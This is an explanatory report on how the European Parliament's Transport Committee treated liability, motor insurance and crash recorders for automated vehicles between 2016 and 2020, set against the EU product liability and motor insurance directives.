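# The European Parliament's Transport Committee on liability and insurance for automated vehicles

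## What is TRAN, and what law did it start from?

The Committee on Transport and Tourism (TRAN) is a standing committee of the European Parliament, the elected chamber that makes EU law together with the Council, which represents national governments. Since 2016 TRAN has taken positions on who is liable when a self-driving vehicle injures someone and who pays the victim until liability is settled, though these questions are somewhat outside its usual work. It has also called for such vehicles to carry crash recorders.

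TRAN's remit, set out in the rules of procedure of the European Parliament (2024), covers rail, road, air and water transport, postal services and tourism. It includes transport safety but not civil liability, the law of who must compensate whom. Civil liability belongs to the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), whose field includes civil and commercial law and ethical questions about new technologies, according to EU Monitor's *Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI)*. TRAN therefore has a strong claim to speak about automated vehicles themselves, but a much weaker claim to speak about liability for the harm they cause.

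### How TRAN can state a position

TRAN has the most influence when it leads on a proposed law. It then appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's text, and its amendments go to the full Parliament for a vote. In April 2026, for example, TRAN scheduled a vote on a report about new rules for vehicle registration documents, as listed on the European Parliament's *Komisja Transportu i Turystyki* page. TRAN has not led on any of the main liability laws.

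The committee can also draft an own-initiative report, which proposes a non-binding resolution that is not tied to a bill. The full Parliament then votes on the resolution. Ridley (2021) explains in *The European Parliament as legislator* that a simple majority of the members present is enough to pass it, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, must report within three months on what it has done about the requests in the text. Such reports also carry an explanatory statement, but the rapporteur alone is responsible for it and members do not vote on it, so it is poor evidence of what the committee thinks.

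On liability, TRAN has most often sent an opinion to another committee. Under the 2018 rules (European Parliament, 2018), an opinion consisted of amendments to a proposed law or, if there was none, suggestions for the lead committee's resolution. The lead committee had to vote on these and annex the opinion to its report. It could reject all of them, and an ordinary opinion-giving committee could not then take its rejected amendments to the full Parliament. Because the opinion was annexed, anyone studying TRAN's influence can compare what it asked for with what the lead committee adopted.

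Until 2024 there was also a stronger kind of opinion. When a file fell almost equally within the fields of two committees, or had parts that belonged to different ones, Parliament's Conference of Presidents (its President and the leaders of the political groups) could make one committee the lead and the other an "associated committee". The chairs and rapporteurs divided the text into areas of exclusive and shared competence. The lead committee had to accept without a vote any amendment on a matter within the associated committee's exclusive competence. On shared matters, the lead committee voted and could reject an amendment, but the associated committee could then put it directly to the full Parliament.

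TRAN had this status for its first text on the subject, which was on JURI's robotics file. The rule complicates any claim about influence. If a sentence that TRAN wrote about road transport appears in JURI's robotics resolution, the wording came from TRAN, but JURI may have had to accept it. If the sentence is about civil liability, JURI presumably accepted it because a majority of its members agreed, since liability is JURI's own field and it is hard to see how TRAN could have claimed exclusive competence over it.

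The rules of the European Parliament (2023) kept the same wording under a new number. Parliament then abolished the associated-committee procedure from 16 July 2024, as *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (Mańko, 2024) records. In return, the current rule (European Parliament, 2025) allows any opinion-giving committee, with a few exceptions, to take its rejected amendments to the full Parliament. But a committee can no longer make another committee accept a text without voting on it.

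### What a request for legislation can do

TRAN wrote two of its three main texts for "INL" files, in which Parliament asks the Commission to propose a law. Normally only the Commission can propose an EU law, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016) lets Parliament request one. The request needs the votes of a majority of all members, not just of those voting. In 2017, when Parliament had 751 seats, that meant 376 votes. The robotics resolution got 396, only 20 more than it needed.

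If the Commission makes no proposal, the treaty requires only that it give Parliament its reasons. Agreements between the two institutions add deadlines. The revised Framework Agreement that the European Parliament (2026) approved in March 2026 gives the Commission three months to reply to a request for a proposal. The Commission must then bring forward a proposal within a year, put one in the following year's work programme, or give detailed reasons for doing neither. Ridley describes much the same timetable under the earlier arrangements, and notes that the Commission still has the final say.

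The Commission responded poorly to the European Parliament's legislative requests before 2019. Parliament complained that the Commission had not followed up most of the requests adopted since 2011 with an appropriate proposal, and that it generally missed its deadlines. An Article 225 request can force the Commission to answer, but it cannot force a law, let alone one with the content Parliament wanted. A committee that has only given an opinion on the request has even less influence.

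### Who paid after a crash

If a car with automated driving functions had hit a cyclist in 2016, three bodies of law would have been relevant, all written with human drivers in mind. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas point out in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability* that the EU had no harmonised liability rules for automated vehicles.

The cyclist would normally start with national traffic liability law, which differed by country. In Germany, the keeper of the vehicle, roughly the person who runs it for their own use and at their own cost, is liable for injuries caused by its operation even if not at fault, except in cases of force majeure. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. In England, then still in the EU, the cyclist had to prove negligence, meaning that the driver owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. In France, a special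 statute has since 1985 allowed an injured pedestrian or cyclist to recover from the driver or keeper almost regardless of fault.

These differences may not often change the result after an ordinary crash, but they can decide the case when software causes the crash. The German cyclist does not have to explain why the car failed to brake, while the English cyclist has to show that someone was careless, even though there may be no such person.

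The cyclist could also claim against the manufacturer under the 1985 Product Liability Directive. It makes producers strictly liable for damage caused by defects in their products, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Producers include the maker of the finished car, the maker of a component and the company that imports the car into the EU, and the victim can claim the full sum from any of them. The directive harmonised the field completely, so member states could not adopt a general regime more generous to victims, and only the EU could legislate to close any gaps for automated vehicles.

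Although liability was strict, Article 4 still required the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product was defective if it lacked the safety that the public at large was entitled to expect, taking into account how the maker presented it, what uses were foreseeable and when it went into circulation. A victim could manage this for a snapped brake cable, but would probably need expert witnesses and data held by the manufacturer to show that a driving system misjudged a cyclist and that this fell short of the safety the public could expect.

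The Court of Justice had eased this burden a little in a 2015 case about pacemakers. It held that where products of one series have a potential defect, a court may treat all of them as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. That reasoning might help an injured person when thousands of cars run the same software, but they would still have to prove that the defect caused the crash.

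The directive's age caused other difficulties. It covered "movables" and electricity, and lawyers disputed whether that included software. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas think it covered the software a vehicle needs to operate, including updates, but they concede that the point was uncertain and recommend an amendment to settle it. Producers were liable only for defects that existed when the product went into circulation, meaning when it left the manufacturing process and entered the market, but a car's software can change long after that. The Court had also held that the directive does not cover service providers who use defective products, so a company running driverless taxis would fall outside it unless it counted as a producer too.

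In practice, an insurer usually pays the cyclist, rather than the driver or the manufacturer, because of the Motor Insurance Directive. The directive obliges member states to ensure that vehicles based in their territory are insured against liability to others, and it gives the injured person a direct claim against the insurer of the person responsible. Where liability is clear and the loss has been quantified, the insurer must make a reasoned offer within three months. If the vehicle is uninsured or unidentified, a national guarantee body pays the compensation.

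This system is good for victims, but the insurer has to pay only if somebody insured is liable, because the directive governs insurance and leaves liability to national law. The German keeper's insurer pays for the software failure because the keeper is liable even without fault. An English insurer in 2016 could have argued that its driver had not been negligent. The UK closed that gap with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer directly liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself.

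### Getting the money back from the manufacturer

An insurer that has paid a victim may be able to recover the money from the manufacturer. Suppose it has paid the cyclist €300,000 and believes the car's software was to blame. The 1985 directive left recourse between liable parties to national law. National laws generally let the insurer take over either the victim's claim against the manufacturer or its own customer's right to a contribution from the manufacturer as a party liable for the same harm. Taking over another person's claim in this way is called subrogation.

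An insurer that takes over a claim has to prove damage, defect and causation, just as the victim would. Damage is simple to prove, since the insurer has just paid for it. Defect and causation are as hard to prove as before, and the manufacturer can argue that an inattentive driver was the real cause, in which case the two sides may split the cost. The directive also did not cover damage to business property or to the defective car itself, and a claim expired ten years after the product went into circulation, although many cars stay on the road longer.

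An insurer is better placed than a cyclist to pursue such a case, because it has lawyers and engineers and may see the same fault in many claims. But it will also weigh the cost of pursuing the case against the sum at stake, and may well decide not to for a dented door or a broken wrist. Motor insurers then bear the cost and pass it on to vehicle owners through premiums. Much of the argument over insurance is about whether that is acceptable when the vehicle was driving itself.

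### Why the level of automation matters

How often these problems arise depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale for this comes from SAE International, an engineering body, and runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road and supervises. From level 3 upwards the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. A level 3 system works only in set conditions, and a human must be ready to take over when it signals or fails. A level 4 system also works only in set conditions but deals with its own failures. A level 5 system does the same without being limited to set conditions.

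For liability, the big step is from level 2 to level 3. If a level 2 car hits the cyclist, the driver was supposed to be watching, and failing to step in is ordinary carelessness, which existing law can deal with. At level 3 the driver was entitled to leave the driving to the system, so the question of fault narrows to a few seconds: did the car ask the driver to take over, and was there time to respond? Witnesses are unlikely to know, and the answer may exist only in the car's own data.

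At level 4 the human is no longer driving. A person asleep on the back seat has breached no duty of care, so a rule based on the driver's fault has nobody to apply to. German-style keeper liability still works, which is one reason automation causes more problems in some legal systems than in others. The Motor Insurance Directive requires cover for injuries to passengers but not to the driver, and it is not obvious which of the two someone is after handing control to the car.

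Traffic law was also changing, though slowly. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, to which most EU countries belong, required every vehicle to have a driver able to control it. A 2016 amendment allowed systems that take over driving tasks, provided they meet UN technical rules or the driver can override them or switch them off. Vehicles still needed a human driver. Some manufacturers voluntarily went further. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept all liability for its cars in autonomous mode. Such a promise helps Volvo's customers but not people harmed by another company's car.

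None of this was urgent when TRAN began. According to Parltrack's summary of TRAN's 2018 report, vehicles at automation levels 1 and 2 were already on the market, and level 3 and above were expected only between 2020 and 2030. German regulators approved a level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz in December 2021, within the forecast period.

### TRAN's texts

The table lists TRAN's three main texts. Details of the robotics file come from the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), and details of the AI liability file come from Parltrack. The votes shown are the full Parliament's votes on the final resolutions. For the two opinions, the votes measure support for JURI's text, so we can't tell from them how many members agreed with TRAN.

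| TRAN's text | TRAN's role | Rapporteur | Vote in the full Parliament (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on civil law rules on robotics, 2016 | Associated committee; JURI led | Mady Delvaux for JURI | 396, 123, 85 (February 2017) |
| Report on autonomous driving in European transport, 2018 | Lead committee | Wim van de Camp for TRAN | 585, 85, 26 (January 2019) |
| Opinion on civil liability for AI, 2020 | Opinion-giving committee; JURI led | Cláudia Monteiro de Aguiar for TRAN; Axel Voss for JURI | 626, 25, 40 (October 2020) |

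## Who did TRAN say should pay when an automated vehicle causes harm?

TRAN first gave its own answer in 2020, when it proposed that the producer should be liable first, then the operator, and that a driver who used the system properly should not be liable. In 2016 it had asked for new liability rules without saying who should pay under them. In 2018 it adopted a report on autonomous driving, but JURI had written the main passages on liability. The 2020 opinion is the most useful of the three texts, although it misstates an important point of existing law.

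### The 2016 opinion

TRAN adopted its opinion on robotics in November 2016 by 22 votes to 5, with Georg Mayer as rapporteur. The opinion appears after the explanatory statement in JURI's report, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Much of the opinion concerns subjects other than liability, such as satellite navigation, drones and jobs.

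TRAN's main idea on liability was to separate "automated" from "autonomous" vehicles. An automated vehicle carries out some driving operations by itself while the driver monitors it continuously. TRAN considered the driver entirely responsible for driving such a car, so the liability rules could stay as they were. An autonomous vehicle performs all the driving operations and needs neither monitoring nor intervention. TRAN thought the rules had to change for these vehicles.

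This works well enough for level 2 and level 4 cars, but not for level 3 cars. A level 3 driver does not have to watch the road continuously but must still take over when the car asks, so the car fits neither of TRAN's categories. TRAN noticed the difficulty and stressed that a driver's reaction time in an unplanned takeover is vitally important, but it only called on "the stakeholders" to provide realistic values. Those stakeholders presumably include carmakers, whose liability could depend on the values chosen.

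TRAN also asked the Commission to develop a civil liability regime for autonomous vehicles, including rules on the burden of proof. It wanted responsibilities clearly divided between designers, component makers, vehicle assemblers, service providers and end users, but did not say which of them should compensate an injured cyclist. It said this division should ensure passengers' safety and rights, data protection and protection against piracy. It covered people outside the vehicle only in a general remark that accidents will still happen and will raise questions about compensating victims.

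JURI adopted TRAN's sentence on reaction time almost word for word. It also listed liability and insurance among the things autonomous vehicles would affect. But its report left out both TRAN's distinction between automated and autonomous vehicles and its request for a clear division of responsibilities, the parts of the opinion that dealt most directly with who should pay.

In March 2018 Parliament adopted another TRAN text, *A European strategy on Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems* (2018), which covers vehicles and roadside equipment that exchange data. It recommended a framework of liability rules for connected transport but did not specify who should be liable.

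### The 2018 report and JURI's part in it

Wim van de Camp's first draft of the European Parliament's autonomous driving report, *Projet de rapport sur les véhicules autonomes dans les transports européens* (2018), had very little on liability. His proposed resolution referred to it directly only once, in a request for crash recorders to help settle it. He wanted regulatory frameworks in place as soon as possible because he expected fully autonomous vehicles on the market by 2030, but he did not list liability among the things the frameworks should cover. He also wanted rules on the responsibilities of drivers and operators at every level of automation, but did not include manufacturers.

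Wim van de Camp later tabled 26 amendments to his own draft, which are listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Wim van de CAMP related to 2018/2089(INI)*. None concerns who should be liable, and several are about inland shipping and railways.

TRAN adopted the final text, the European Parliament's *Report on autonomous driving in European transport* (2018), by 33 votes to 3 in November 2018. By then the text contained much more on liability, most of it from JURI.

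| Paragraph | Subject | Where the wording came from |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | A clear liability regime, as soon as possible | Van de Camp's draft; the mention of liability is a later addition |
| 20 | Existing EU directives did not anticipate autonomous vehicles | JURI |
| 21 | Who should bear the damage, and whether liability should shift to manufacturers | JURI |
| 41 | More road tests, partly to inform liability rules | JURI |
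| 42 and 43 | No-fault insurance and uncapped damages | JURI |
| 64 | Responsibilities and rights of manufacturers, drivers and operators | Van de Camp's draft; manufacturers are a later addition |

JURI had adopted its opinion in October 2018 by 22 votes to 0, with Emil Radev as rapporteur. The first five numbered paragraphs of that opinion became paragraphs 20, 21, 41, 42 and 43 of TRAN's report, with no changes except a shortened directive title and two added commas.

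The two committees had swapped roles since 2016, with TRAN now leading and JURI as the associated committee. If their chairs and rapporteurs treated civil liability as JURI's exclusive field, which seems likely, TRAN had to accept these paragraphs without a vote. Its members then voted for the report as a whole, so it is fair to say that TRAN adopted them. But the thinking on manufacturers in paragraph 21 is JURI's.

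Paragraphs 19 and 64 are better evidence of what TRAN itself wanted, though both are limited. In paragraph 64, TRAN asked for comprehensive rules on manufacturers, drivers and operators at every level of automation, and wanted drivers and operators to learn of their responsibilities through clear labelling or similar means. Adding manufacturers was significant because rules covering only drivers and operators would have missed the party most likely to have caused a software failure. The idea may have come from a member of TRAN or from the industry committee, whose opinion had asked for clear rules on the liability of manufacturers and operators.

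### Did TRAN endorse manufacturer liability in 2018?

Paragraph 21 is the report's most important passage on liability, and people have misread it. In it, Parliament asked for clarity about who should bear the damage when a fully autonomous vehicle causes an accident. For cars that can either drive themselves or be driven by a person, Parliament wanted the responsible party to be clear "beyond a shadow of a doubt" in each scenario.

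Parliament then saw a need to examine whether shifting liability to the manufacturer would be justified. The manufacturer would be liable regardless of negligence, because it had created a risk by putting an autonomous vehicle on the market. Parliament also wanted to know whether road safety duties for owners and instruction duties for drivers might compensate for the shift. It asked the Commission to carry out a thorough assessment, adapt the legal framework and introduce new rules "if necessary".

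This would have been a large change. Manufacturers were already strictly liable under the 1985 directive, but only for defects. If a manufacturer were liable simply for putting the car on the road, the cyclist would presumably no longer have to prove that the driving system was defective.

The reasoning for the shift is hard to follow. JURI, which wrote this passage, wanted to examine whether the shift could be justified by the view that technical factors had so far caused only a very small proportion of accidents. That seems like a reason not to hold manufacturers liable. JURI did not explain, but perhaps it meant that technical factors will cause most accidents once human error disappears, or that manufacturers could afford to cover such rare events.

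TRAN asked whether a shift to manufacturer liability was justified, but did not endorse one. Agence Europe's *Autonomous cars; European Parliament proposes initial approach to liability issues*, a news report published shortly before the plenary vote in January 2019, wrongly described the text as "in favour of implementing manufacturer's liability".

Agence Europe was more careful after Parliament adopted the resolution. The only point about liability in its report, *Artificial intelligence European Parliament calls for a strategy on data*, is the call for a clear regime. Parliament's official summary, *Autonomous driving in European transport* (2019), also records a proposal to clarify the rules, but no preference for holding manufacturers liable.

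Members seem to have cared more about other issues than about liability. Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to present a data access strategy* names data as one of the main points of debate around TRAN's vote. In his explanatory statement, Van de Camp included data protection, the use of vehicle data and cyber security among his priorities, but mentioned liability only as one of many open issues.

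### The order of responsibility in 2020

TRAN went much further in its opinion on civil liability for AI, the European Parliament's *Opinión de la Comisión de Transportes y Turismo* (2020), which it adopted by 49 votes to 0 that July. Members had some disagreements before the vote and proposed many changes to the draft by the rapporteur, Cláudia Monteiro de Aguiar.

The first change was to how TRAN described the driver's position. The draft said only that AI affected a vehicle's autonomy "and consequently" civil liability. One amendment, which Parltrack reproduces, proposed a "sliding transfer" of liability from the driver to other parties as vehicles become more autonomous. TRAN accepted the idea in paragraph 1. In paragraph 12 it asked for carefully designed liability rules at each level of automation, so that liability shifts smoothly from resting fully with the driver to resting fully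 with the manufacturer and operator.

The sliding scale improves on the two categories of 2016 because it leaves room for level 3. A court can use it to split damages between two parties, but it does not establish whom an injured cyclist should claim against. Separate rules for each level could settle that, but TRAN did not draft any or say at which level the driver stops being liable.

Under paragraph 6, the producer or developer is responsible first. If that party turns out not to be responsible, and an operator has more control over the system than its owner or user, the burden of proof passes to that operator. TRAN reasoned that each obligation should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk.

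TRAN seems to have moved the operator down the order of who should pay as it worked on the text. Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Carles PUIGDEMONT I CASAMAJÓ related to 2020/2014(INL)* shows an earlier version of the passage, which begins with the operator's higher degree of control and has no prior condition about whether the producer is responsible. TRAN added that condition in the adopted text.

TRAN's order of responsibility gives a sensible result if, for example, a driverless taxi hits a cyclist. The manufacturer would first have to show that it was not responsible, perhaps by proving that the taxi company had ignored a broken sensor. The burden would then pass to the company, because it has more control over the taxi than the passenger does.

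Responsibility is harder to assign for a privately owned car. If the owner was asleep on the back seat and the manufacturer clears itself, it isn't obvious who the operator is, because TRAN did not define the word. The operator might be the owner, or the manufacturer if it supervises the car remotely, or there might be no operator with more control than the owner. TRAN also did not say what happens if the operator clears itself too. Paragraph 12 seems to make the manufacturer and operator responsible together, while paragraph 6 makes them responsible one after the other.

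In paragraph 7, TRAN wanted victims to receive compensation quickly, whatever the chain of liability. This is also in some tension with paragraph 14, where it wanted liability to fall on the best-placed party after due judicial process. That process could take years if one company after another tries to clear itself. It would help if insurers paid victims first and recovered the money later, but the order of responsibility does not provide for this.

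### When is the driver off the hook?

Under paragraph 9, a driver is not liable if it is established that they used the automated system legitimately. TRAN combined this protection with duties to inform drivers, who should have proper training and know the system's limits. The car should also remind them periodically that they are responsible for checking its condition.

What counts as legitimate use must depend on the level of automation. A driver who stops watching the road is misusing a level 2 system but may be using a level 3 system as intended. TRAN did not say who must prove legitimate use, which could decide the case after a level 3 crash. It also protected only the driver, and did not say whether the vehicle's keeper should remain liable without fault, as keepers are in Germany.

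Members also differed over how much blame to put on users. Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Sara CERDAS related to 2020/2014(INL)* includes a proposal to attribute harm to the "improper use" of AI instead of its "operation", as the draft had done. TRAN's adopted recital refers simply to the use of these technologies. This wording is better because a car can injure someone even when everybody has used it correctly.

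In paragraph 5, TRAN also asked for legal requirements for high-risk AI, but did not want the law to classify whole sectors, such as transport, as high-risk in advance. It preferred to assess specific fields, taking account of how automated a system is and how much it learns on its own.

The "high-risk" label mattered because JURI was working on a scheme that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. TRAN's approach would let the law treat a driverless taxi differently from a program that plans lorry routes, which seems reasonable. But TRAN did not say whether automated cars were high-risk, so an injured cyclist could not tell from its opinion whether the stricter rules would apply.

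### A mistake about the burden of proof

TRAN based its order of responsibility on the claim in paragraph 6 that, under current product safety rules, the producer remains liable unless someone proves otherwise, and that producers or developers bear the burden of proof. It wanted to extend this principle to all AI products.

The claim is wrong for a victim seeking compensation under the 1985 directive, because Article 4 put the burden of proof on the injured person. In its robotics report, to which it annexed TRAN's 2016 opinion, JURI had cited this as a reason why the directive might not be enough for robots.

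TRAN may have been thinking of the producer's defences, which the producer does have to prove once the victim has proved damage, defect and causation. One such defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. Or TRAN may have been thinking of product safety law, which regulates what companies may sell and often requires them to show that their products comply. Either way, the cyclist would still have to prove that the driving system was defective.

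The claim appears to have come from an amendment tabled in May 2020, which reads "the producer remains liable unless proven otherwise" in the English text on Parltrack. TRAN kept the substance and added developers.

The mistake made a big change look like a modest extension of an existing principle to AI. Requiring the maker of a driving system to prove that it was not responsible would have reversed the rule in Article 4, greatly helping victims and exposing producers to many more claims. There are good arguments for doing this, above all that the manufacturer holds the data and understands the software, but TRAN did not make them, probably because it thought the law already placed the burden of proof on producers. In 2016 it had asked the Commission for new rules on the burden of proof, which would have been an odd request if the burden already lay with the producer.

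### Could the vehicle itself be liable?

JURI had raised a more radical idea in its 2017 robotics report, asking the Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated robots their own legal status in the long run. These "electronic persons" would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

A robot has no money, so somebody else would still have to fund any compensation. JURI's other options suggest that the money might come from compulsory insurance taken out by producers or owners, or from a compensation fund paid into by the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user. A registration number would link each robot to its fund. Contributors might have their own liability limited in return. This could give the cyclist an easier claim against the fund but a weaker one against the manufacturer.

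JURI asked the Commission only to study the idea of electronic persons. In the same report, it said that, at least for now, a human and not a robot must be responsible. TRAN had not asked for electronic persons in 2016, and its list of parties included only people and businesses.

In paragraph 8 of its 2020 opinion, TRAN said that ultimate responsibility must always rest with natural and legal persons (human beings and bodies such as companies), however automated a vehicle is. It argued that this would provide legal certainty and encourage investment.

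An earlier amendment, listed on Parltrack, would have left companies out by requiring that "ultimately a natural person must be responsible". The adopted text names legal persons too. If only natural persons could be responsible, every crash would have to be traced to an individual, perhaps an engineer or the car's owner, who would usually be much less able to pay than a carmaker.

JURI's rapporteur had also moved away from electronic persons, so TRAN was not arguing against JURI here. Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)* reproduces a passage of JURI's 2020 draft, which called it "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" on the grounds that any harm they do results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

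JURI's wording also leaves less room for interpretation. If the law gave a car legal personality, the car would arguably be a legal person, and making it liable would be consistent with TRAN's paragraph 8. TRAN almost certainly meant companies and other existing bodies, but it did not say so.

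## What did TRAN want from motor insurance and crash recorders?

TRAN's order of responsibility could leave an injured cyclist waiting for years while companies argue over who is liable. Insurance can shorten the wait by paying the cyclist before liability is settled, and a crash recorder can provide evidence to help settle it. In its 2018 report, TRAN suggested no-fault insurance, rejected any limit on compensation and called for compulsory recorders. By 2020 it no longer mentioned no-fault insurance or limits, but it still wanted recorders. EU law now requires them in new cars, but lawmakers designed the ordinary recorder for safety research, so it is poorly suited to helping settle liability.

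### No-fault insurance

No-fault insurance pays the victim without first establishing who was to blame. Paragraph 42 of the European Parliament's 2018 report on autonomous driving calls a no-fault framework for damage from autonomous vehicles "a possible solution" to gaps in the existing rules. Van de Camp's draft did not mention insurance. JURI wrote this paragraph and paragraph 43, which covers compensation.

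The suggestion is one sentence long and doesn't specify who would buy the insurance, whether it would cover the person in the driver's seat or whether the victim could still sue. Very different schemes would fit it. The vehicle's insurer could pay anyone the vehicle injures and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which is roughly how the UK's 2018 Act works. Or victims could give up the right to sue and claim from a public fund instead. New Zealand has had a scheme like this in place of most injury lawsuits since the 1970s.

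The case for no-fault insurance is strongest in countries where compensation depends on someone having been careless. With it, the English cyclist of 2016 would have had to show only that the vehicle caused the injury, and would not have needed an expert to explain the software. For a related reason, the opinion on TRAN's report from IMCO, Parliament's internal market committee, called for clear legislation on liability and insurance, so that injured people would not bear risks that were still unknown.

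In Germany and France the cyclist would gain less, because both countries already let a cyclist recover damages without proving fault. The person in the driver's seat might gain more, since the Motor Insurance Directive does not require cover for a driver's own injuries.

The main argument against a no-fault scheme is that vehicle owners might pay for software faults through their premiums, which would give manufacturers less reason to fix them. The scheme therefore needs a workable way to recover money from manufacturers, which paragraph 42 does not mention. Insurers and manufacturers would still argue about defects, but the cyclist would not have to wait for the outcome.

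Limiting such a scheme to autonomous vehicles is also hard. If a car can drive itself or be driven by a person, the cyclist might have to prove that the system was in control before the no-fault insurer would pay. Covering all motor vehicles would avoid this, but it would be a much larger reform, and the EU had left liability in this area to national law.

### No limit on compensation

In paragraph 43, Parliament opposed any limit on liability based on the "nature and extent" of the damage. "Nature" presumably means the kind of loss, such as medical costs, lost earnings or pain, and "extent" the amount.

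Paragraph 43 presents this as a position Parliament had already taken in its robotics resolution of February 2017, but that resolution was narrower. Unlike paragraph 43, it excluded damage to property and objected only to restrictions imposed solely because a non-human agent had caused the harm. A country could therefore have kept a cap on compensation if the cap applied equally to human drivers.

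Read literally, paragraph 43 would rule out caps that already existed. German law limits the keeper's liability without fault for deaths and injuries to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the damage. The 1985 Product Liability Directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap had to be at least 70 million ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. Such a cap might matter if a fleet of cars ran the same faulty software.

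The argument for paragraph 43 is that caps reduce compensation most for the people with the worst injuries. The cost of caring for a child for fifty years could exceed a limit that most victims' claims would never reach. It also seems unfair for victims to receive less because software was driving.

Lawmakers often combine strict liability with a cap. The liable party has to pay even without fault, but in exchange it knows the most it could owe. Insurers also find a limited risk easier to price. A cap could be important for automated vehicles because one bad software update might cause many crashes in the same week.

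Unlimited liability is also of little use to a victim if the liable party cannot pay what its insurance doesn't cover. If a small taxi company owes €20 million and has €10 million of cover, it will probably go bankrupt, and the victim will not receive the full sum. The Motor Insurance Directive sets minimum amounts of cover, and paragraph 43 contains no request to raise them.

Paragraphs 42 and 43 are also hard to combine, because no-fault schemes often control their costs by paying standard or limited sums. Paying every victim in full without first establishing fault would be expensive, and neither committee estimated the cost.

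### Why the 2020 opinion asked for less

TRAN's 2020 opinion on AI liability was more cautious about insurance than its 2018 report, which had stressed growing evidence that the existing insurance and liability rules would not be adequate. In paragraph 11 of the opinion, TRAN asked for further analysis of whether the Motor Insurance Directive and the driving licence directive need adapting to automated functions. It also asked for quick compensation, whatever the chain of liability. No-fault insurance has the same aim, but TRAN did not specify who should provide the money.

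At least one member wanted to keep the stronger demands. Parltrack's *8 Amendments of Tilly METZ related to 2020/2014(INL)* (2020) lists two proposals from Metz that closely follow the 2018 wording. Amendment 29 gave two possible solutions, either a no-fault insurance framework for autonomous vehicles or an "eventual reassessment" of the Motor Insurance Directive. The adopted opinion does not mention no-fault insurance, but its paragraph 11 resembles the second option.

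Metz's amendment 46 would have repeated the demand for "no limitation of liability", in almost the same words as paragraph 43, at the end of a paragraph on product safety, victims' remedies and litigation costs. That paragraph became paragraph 7 of the adopted opinion. Like Metz's version, it refers to the EU's "vision zero" target for road deaths, but it ends with the request for quick compensation instead of the demand for unlimited liability.

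This does not prove that TRAN had come to favour caps. Committees often drop wording to reach a compromise, and the vote on the final opinion was unanimous. TRAN still said in recital C, part of the opinion's introductory reasoning, that a harmonised regime was necessary to ensure full compensation for all damage caused by AI systems, an aim that would be hard to reconcile with a cap. But TRAN left the point out of its numbered requests while JURI was preparing a scheme with caps, so JURI had no clear objection from TRAN to answer.

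### How the recorder request changed in 2018

An event data recorder stores technical data from just before, during and just after a crash. The European Parliament's French version of Van de Camp's draft called for legislation requiring recorders that comply with the eCall regulation, to clarify liability questions and deal with them as soon as possible. eCall automatically calls the emergency number 112 after a serious crash and sends the car's location.

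eCall was an odd model, because its purpose is to bring help quickly and not to preserve evidence for a court. Van de Camp may have chosen it because it was an existing EU rule about data from crashed cars, with its own privacy safeguards.

The table lists amendments that members proposed, drawn from Parltrack's page on Van de Camp, its page on the whole procedure, and its *14 Amendments of Ismail ERTUG related to 2018/2089(INI)* (2018).

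| Text | Vehicles covered | Rules the recorder should follow | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Camp's draft | Not specified | eCall regulation | Liability |
| Amendment 93 | Not specified | eCall regulation and planned UN rules on data storage for automated driving | Liability |
| Amendment 94, Van de Camp | Not specified | Revised General Safety Regulation | Accident investigation and liability |
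| Amendment 96, Ertug | Highly automated vehicles | eCall regulation | Liability |
| Adopted paragraph 30 | Not specified | Revised General Safety Regulation | Accident investigation and determining responsibility |

The General Safety Regulation sets safety requirements that vehicles must meet before manufacturers can sell them in the EU. Referring to it made more sense than referring to eCall because the Commission had already proposed to cover recorders in the revised regulation.

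TRAN also adopted Ertug's idea that lawmakers should review the legislation regularly and update it where necessary. It was probably right not to adopt Ertug's restriction to highly automated vehicles, since a crash may involve an automated car and an ordinary one, and data from both could help explain it. TRAN also left out the reference to UN work on data storage for automated driving, which turned out to be more relevant to liability than the ordinary recorder.

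Paragraph 30 ends by describing recorders as necessary to determine the responsibilities of the different actors in an accident, a stronger claim than the draft had made. It does not specify who may read the data, although other committees had considered this. IMCO called both the recorder and access to it essential for finding the cause of an accident. JURI wanted an examination of whether users could control access to their data, partly so that they could defend themselves against accusations of liability. According to Parltrack, an amendment to the industry committee's draft opinion would have made "black box" data available to public authorities, especially for investigations and court proceedings.

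TRAN's report supports users' access to vehicle data in general. But the injured cyclist is not a user of the car, so even a strong right of access for users would not give the cyclist the data.

### The conditions TRAN added in 2020

In paragraph 10 of the 2020 opinion, TRAN asked for recording technology for use after serious accidents, with full respect for data protection and privacy law. It said recorders must never serve as permanent tracking systems. It also wanted the technology to make it possible to identify a responsible natural or legal person.

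TRAN did not define "serious accident" or explain how to protect privacy while identifying the person responsible. These aims can conflict because, to use crash data in a claim, someone has to connect the data to a particular car, and usually to the person or company in control of it. EU lawmakers had already dealt with this conflict the previous November by making the ordinary recorder's data anonymous.

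### What the ordinary recorder stores

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the revised General Safety Regulation that TRAN had mentioned, requires recorders in all motor vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022), the requirement applied to new types of cars and vans from July 2022 and to all new cars and vans from July 2024. The Commission's corresponding rules for buses and lorries have applied since 7 January 2026.

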